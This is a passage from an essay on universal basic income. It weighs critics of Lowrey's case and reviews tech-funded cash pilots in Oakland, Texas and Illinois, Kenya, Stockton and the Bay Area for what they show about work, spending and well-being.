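Lowrey does seem to have changed her mind about cost, though. In 2018 she dismissed the problem by pointing to the Bush tax cuts, but in 2026 the taxes needed to pay for a UBI are half of her objection. In the first chapter of her book, she also presented a UBI as a way to "sustain the middle class" through technological change, a hope she gives up in the essay.

Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, is more cheerful about the same future. Most Americans have no job at any given time, because they are children, pensioners, carers or students, and welfare states already have ways to support people who don't work. Technology that produces more with less labour should make this easier. The economics is hard to fault, but the argument doesn't address the attachment to work, since a lawyer of 40, unlike a pensioner, doesn't expect to be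 retired. Bruenig's editor, John Thomason, adds that whether the country will actually provide that support "is another matter entirely".

### The company a UBI keeps

In *With friends like these, who needs the UBI?*, a review for Socialist Worker, Pelkey (2018) objects to Lowrey's allies. The libertarian Charles Murray wants to abolish Medicare, Medicaid, Social Security and the rest of the welfare state and pay people $833 a month instead. Lowrey criticises parts of this plan but treats it as one proposal among many. She also doesn't mention that Murray co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, a notorious book about race and intelligence, even though her book has a chapter on race. Pelkey argues that left and right agree on a UBI only until someone asks who would pay for it and which programmes would be cut.

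Charles Murray's support for a version of UBI doesn't make the policy wrong, and Lowrey told Spotlight on Poverty that other kinds of redistribution could continue alongside it. But Pelkey is right that the details decide who gains. A disabled person who swaps $1,500 a month in benefits for $833 is worse off, though both sides call the policy a basic income. In a New York Times review excerpted by Book Marks, Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, similarly faults Lowrey for blurring the difference between a UBI that takes from the very rich and one that merely turns poor people's existing benefits into cash. By leaving the funding open, she made the book easier to like across the political spectrum. Even the conservative Washington Free Beacon praised its "impressive and readable detail" in *A Case for UBI*.

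Pelkey also objects that a UBI would leave the technology billionaires' wealth and monopolies intact. Lowrey comes close to agreeing when she writes that it would relieve the low pay of gig work "without quashing the business model", but she considers this an advantage.

Liu's *Beyond Redistribution* develops this into an argument about automation. Companies choose which tasks to automate. Shops installed self-checkout machines to cut labour costs by making customers do the work, and Amazon's choices about its warehouses reflect what managers want to control. When technology leaders offer a UBI as the answer to job loss, they present these choices as inevitable and leave workers to argue only about compensation. The state then pays for the damage while the companies keep the technology, the data and the profits. Firms may also automate more aggressively if they know that someone else will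 look after the people they lay off. MIT Technology Review had asked more bluntly whether Silicon Valley was "just attempting to appease those left behind".

The claim that a UBI would encourage automation is the least convincing part. A company deciding whether to buy a machine compares its price with the wages it would save, and a UBI changes neither directly. The company already bears little of the cost of supporting the workers it lays off. A UBI might reduce public anger, and with it the political resistance to automation. This is plausible, but Liu offers no evidence of the effect's size. Much also depends on who pays for the UBI, since taxing the companies that profit from automation would make them bear more of the cost than they do now.

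Liu's point about ownership is stronger. A cheque gives its recipient no say in what a company automates or how. Liu concedes that a UBI could reduce inequality and help displaced workers, but she would add stronger unions, employee ownership and bargaining across whole industries. These measures work better as additions to cash than as replacements for it.

Some sponsors have since moved towards the critics on this, as Altman did when he began to argue for ownership shares. But a share in a national fund still doesn't give workers a vote on what happens in their workplace. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, from July 2026, argues that AI will make it both harder and more necessary for workers to organise.

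## What the tech-funded pilots tested and found

Technology donors have helped to pay for several trials that bear on the questions Altman asked in 2016 about what people would do with a basic income. Three of them have published comparisons with a control group:

| Trial | Payment to each adult | Length | Recipients | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 1,000 people | 2,000 people on $50 a month |
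| Kenya, long-term | About $22 a month | 12 years | 44 villages | 100 villages without payments |
| Kenya, short-term | About $22 a month | 2 years | 80 villages | The same 100 villages |
| Kenya, lump sum | About $500 in total | Paid over two months | 71 villages | The same 100 villages |
| Stockton, California | $500 a month | 2 years | 131 people | 200 people without payments |

### Oakland

Y Combinator's pilot in Oakland produced no findings about basic income. When the incubator announced it in May 2016, Matt Krisiloff expected it to pay fewer than 100 people for six to 12 months, according to Kokalitcheva's *Y Combinator Wants to Test a Revolutionary Economic Idea* (2016). Basic Income News' *After delay, Y Combinator Research presses on with basic income study* (2018) reports that fewer than ten people took part.

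The main obstacle to Altman's pilot was the American welfare system, whose bureaucracy he had complained about. The pilot was delayed because the researchers had trouble making sure that the payments would not disqualify participants from means-tested benefits.

The pilot was meant only as practice in choosing participants, paying them and collecting data. The Billfold's *Y Combinator Is Expanding Its Basic Income Project* (2017) quotes a 2017 proposal in which the researchers wrote that the sample would be "far too small" to answer their real questions. The main study then had to wait for full funding, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Y Combinator Hits Bumps along the Way to Testing Universal Basic Income*.

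The study eventually took place in Texas and Illinois. The risk that participants would lose benefits may have influenced the choice of states, and it certainly affected the design. Illinois passed a law that protected participants' food stamps, cash welfare, child care assistance, Medicaid and energy assistance. Texas protected only Medicaid and energy assistance, but its benefits are less generous. The organisers excluded people on federal disability benefits and people in subsidised housing because they could have lost too much support. The study therefore provides little evidence about some of the Americans who depend most on the state.

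### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

Y Combinator's research arm became OpenResearch, a separate nonprofit. Altman and OpenAI gave more than $24 million to the project but did not run it, according to United for Impact's *8-year study on guaranteed income programs publishes findings*. The monthly payments alone totaled almost $40 million.

Participants were between 21 and 40, and their household incomes averaged about $30,000 and were at most three times the poverty line. Most had answered a letter that offered "$50 or more" a month. Once all 3,000 had enrolled, the researchers randomly picked a third to get $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023. Because the selection was random, the researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the money. Monthly payments of $50 helped keep the control group interested, and 96% of participants answered the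 last big survey.

The recipients worked somewhat less than the control group. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues published *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* in 2024 and revised their estimates in January 2026. They now estimate that the payments reduced the share of people with a job by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week and earned about $1,800 (around 5%) less a year. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents, so a donor would have to pay a household almost $1,400 to leave it $1,000 better off.

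The trial began during the pandemic, when many participants were out of work. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* shows employment rising from 58% to 72% among recipients and from 59% to 74% in the control group, so recipients did not quit their jobs en masse.

The size of the employment gap depends on the data source. In surveys, recipients were 2.3 percentage points less likely to have a job. In records employers file with the state, the difference was 6.6 points, but those records miss much contract and gig work. The 4.1-point figure combines the two sources. Much of the public argument took place in 2024, when the headline figure was 2 points.

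Recipients spent most of their extra free time on leisure. Altman had asked about video games, and Shawn, a recipient who had been working 72 hours a week, told the researchers he now did little "but playing a game really". Nathan cut his 50-hour week in half to spend time with his four-year-old son. Lisa took a lower-paid job with better prospects, and two years later she was earning close to six figures.

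Lisa's story, the kind the technologists hoped for, was not typical. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs and could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but they detected no rise in the number who did. They also found no significant effect on degrees earned, although people in their twenties may have studied a little more.

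These results also count against Lowrey's argument that a basic income would let workers hold out for better pay. Recipients did hold out, but they didn't get better jobs. Their average spell without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's 7.8 months, and they applied for fewer jobs. Lowrey could reply that a thousand people scattered over 19 counties have no effect on what employers offer, and that the trial can't show whether employers might offer more if the whole workforce could refuse bad jobs.

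### Where the money went, and whether it helped

Recipients got $950 a month more than the control group. About $270 of that replaced household income from other sources. In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) measured at least $300 a month in extra spending, mostly on housing, food and cars. Recipients' savings rose a little, but so did their debts, so their net worth was about what it would have been without the extra money. Over $350 a month remains unexplained. The researchers think most of it was spending that people forgot or didn't report, which is a common problem in surveys of this kind.

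The money made people happier for about a year. In the second year their satisfaction with life was no longer significantly higher than the control group's, and by the end there was no sign of a benefit. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found that stress and food security (reliable access to enough food) also improved greatly at first, but the gains soon faded. Recipients went to hospitals and dentists more often, but neither their own reports nor their blood tests showed better physical health.

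Parents who received the money supervised their children more closely and spent more on them. This had no meaningful effect on most of the school results the team could measure, according to the abstract of a companion paper, which Miller gives in *New Research*. These parents also reported more developmental difficulties and stress in their children, possibly because they were watching more closely.

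Three years may be too short for better care or more education to pay off. Still, the results are disappointing for anyone who expected $36,000 to change the course of a poor household's life, though less so for someone who wants poor people to have more to spend and more say over their time.

### The argument over the results

Landry (2024), who reviewed the most rigorous American pilots for the Jain Family Institute, observes that supporters and opponents both quickly claimed the latest results for their side. Fortune's *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted* (2024) says sceptics "contorted" the data to show that guaranteed income doesn't work. In *Did Sam Altman's Basic Income Experiment Succeed or Fail?*, the UBI advocate Santens calculates that the 1.3-hour drop in recipients' weekly work comes to about 15 minutes a day over five days, or "a slightly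 longer lunch".

The average reduction of 1.3 hours a week is correct but misleading, because most of it came from people who had no job at all rather than from everyone working slightly less. If four people in every hundred gave up a 32-hour week and the other 96 changed nothing, the average would also fall by about 1.3 hours. The effect on the labour force would be small, even though those four people's careers would change a lot.

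Some of the disagreement is about values, which better data won't resolve. Altman had said that nobody should judge how recipients spend their time, and by that standard extra leisure is a benefit. Vivalt and colleagues, who were looking for gains to the wider economy, conclude that other productive activities did not make up for the lost work. They also calculate that the reduction in work would reduce tax revenue only modestly.

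The gap in employment and earnings shrank after the payments stopped and was no longer statistically significant, though it had not clearly disappeared. The team kept surveying participants after the trial, and *Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”*, by Bartik, Broockman and colleagues, describes how they will analyse the period up to March 2026. This analysis should show whether time out of work did lasting damage and whether any of the investments in education brought later benefits.

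### Kenya: the same money in three forms

GiveDirectly began paying the villages in its main Kenyan trial in the first half of 2018, more than a year after Lowrey's visit to western Kenya. The charity's big technology donors also include Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey and MacKenzie Scott of Amazon, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can GiveDirectly Show the Value of Universal Basic Income?*, though their gifts may not have been for this trial. The Gates Foundation and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation helped fund the research.

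For *Universal Basic Income* (2023), Banerjee, Faye and colleagues surveyed the villages around the end of 2019, when adults in all three paid groups had received roughly the same amount. People on the two-year and 12-year schemes had been getting identical payments until then, so any difference between them came from what they expected to happen next.

The 12-year villages had 25% more non-farm businesses than the control villages, and those businesses' net revenue almost doubled. People did less paid farm work for others and spent more time on their own businesses, so their total hours hardly changed. They ate more protein and reported less depression.

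The two-year payments helped businesses less than the lump sum or the 12-year payments did. OPB's *It’s one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023) reported that lump-sum recipients "did best", but their lead over the 12-year group was not statistically significant. The evidence that the lump sum outperformed the two-year payments is much stronger.

The researchers reason that a business needs money up front. A woman who wants to open a shop has to buy stock before she can sell anything. She can do that at once with $500, but with $22 a month she has to save. If the payments stop after two years, they may be almost over by the time she has enough. If she has ten more years of payments coming, saving is worth the trouble. In line with this, people in the 12-year villages were far more likely than the others to join savings clubs. But the lump sum improved mental health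 less than the monthly payments did, perhaps because its recipients had put their money at risk and had no more coming.

Two of the five researchers, Michael Faye and Paul Niehaus, are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly. The team registered its main outcomes in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results, and did publish some unfavorable ones. In *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (2020), Banerjee and colleagues found that the villagers had lost the extra income from their new businesses, at a time when Covid coincided with the lean season before harvest. Hunger, sickness and depression were still modestly lower than in the control villages.

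The published comparison of the three schemes covers only about the first two years, and the longest payments are due to run until 2030. GiveDirectly is preparing a ten-year follow-up of Kenyans who received cash in an earlier study. In early follow-up results, these recipients spent about 12% more than similar households.

### Stockton and the reviews of small pilots

The Economic Security Project gave $1 million to the Stockton trial, known as SEED, which paid 131 residents $500 a month from February 2019 to January 2021 (West and Castro, 2023, *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*). In the first year, recipients had steadier incomes and better health, and the share with a full-time job rose from 28% to 40%, compared with a rise from 32% to 37% in the control group. Lowrey covered these results in The Atlantic in March 2021, under the headline "Stockton's Basic-Income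 Experiment Pays Off".

The headline overstated the evidence on jobs. Recipients gained seven percentage points more than the control group, or about nine people. With groups of 131 and 200, chance can easily produce a difference of ten points in either direction. The second year fell during the pandemic, and KQED's *Study Shows Limits of Stockton's Guaranteed Income Program During Pandemic* reported less impressive results.

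The same problem affects many of the pilots after Stockton. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (September 2026) reviewed more than 40 of them and concluded that cash "strengthens" employment. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, counted at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. Thirty were randomised trials with published results on employment, and on average the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points.

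That seems to contradict the result from Texas and Illinois, but a simple average gives a trial with 100 recipients as much weight as one with 1,000. Only four of the 30 trials had at least 500 recipients. The payments also differed. Vivalt and colleagues cite a trial that gave low-income mothers $333 a month and found no effect on their employment. For a payment of $1,000 a month, the OpenResearch trial is a much better guide than the average.

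The newest pilots, in the San Francisco Bay Area, received funding from Google and paid roughly $1,300 a month for a year. Eli Tan of The New York Times followed some of the recipients and described them in Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). One recipient, Ms Weeks, was a community college student with a toddler. Within three months she was also supporting her mother and sister, who slept on an air mattress and the couch. Others took their children to an amusement park for the first time or ordered whatever they liked in a restaurant. Tan said such things "made all the difference" to people that year.

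There is no reason to doubt Tan's account, but it has no control group, and the results of a one-year pilot can mislead. Recipients in Texas and Illinois were also happier in the first year, and Vivalt and colleagues note that they might have drawn different conclusions about well-being if they had stopped then.

### What a pilot leaves out

The trials provide evidence on two old disputes. Most people who get a modest basic income keep working, although in the United States a few stop. Cash also relieves hardship, most clearly in Kenya, where people started with much less. The trials don't show how a country would fare if AI took most of its jobs.

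One reason is that the payments end. A 30-year-old who knows the money will stop in three years would be unwise to give up a career for it. In Texas and Illinois, the employment gap widened during the study, then began to narrow as the last payment approached and recipients looked harder for work. A payment for life might well lead more people to stop working. It might also make it easier to risk a long course of training, much as the promise of ten more years of payments encouraged Kenyans to save for a business.

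The American trials also paid too few people to affect prices or wages. If everybody in Chicago received $1,000 a month, landlords might raise rents and employers might have to offer more for unpleasant work. Only the Kenyan trial paid whole communities. Wages rose there, and workers from outside the paid villages seem to have filled the farm jobs that recipients left. A country that paid everyone could not fill jobs with workers from nearby villages that received no payments.

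The pilots also didn't test the effects of taxation, since nobody in these places paid a tax to fund the payments. In the 12-year villages, donors elsewhere provided all the money. It added about 15% to what people would otherwise have spent, which brought new customers to new shops. A government would have to take most of the money from the same economy that received it, and the higher taxes would affect how much people work.

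The recipients were mostly poor, so it is doubtful that the results would hold for the professionals whose jobs AI now threatens. Even within the OpenResearch trial, income seems to have fallen more for people who started above the poverty line than for those who started below it.

Above all, the recipients lived in an economy with jobs. In the third year of the OpenResearch trial, the average recipient's household income was about $57,700, roughly a fifth of which was the $12,000 from the study. People who worked less did so by choice and could usually look for another job if they changed their minds. In a society with few jobs, people would have the free time whether they wanted it or not.
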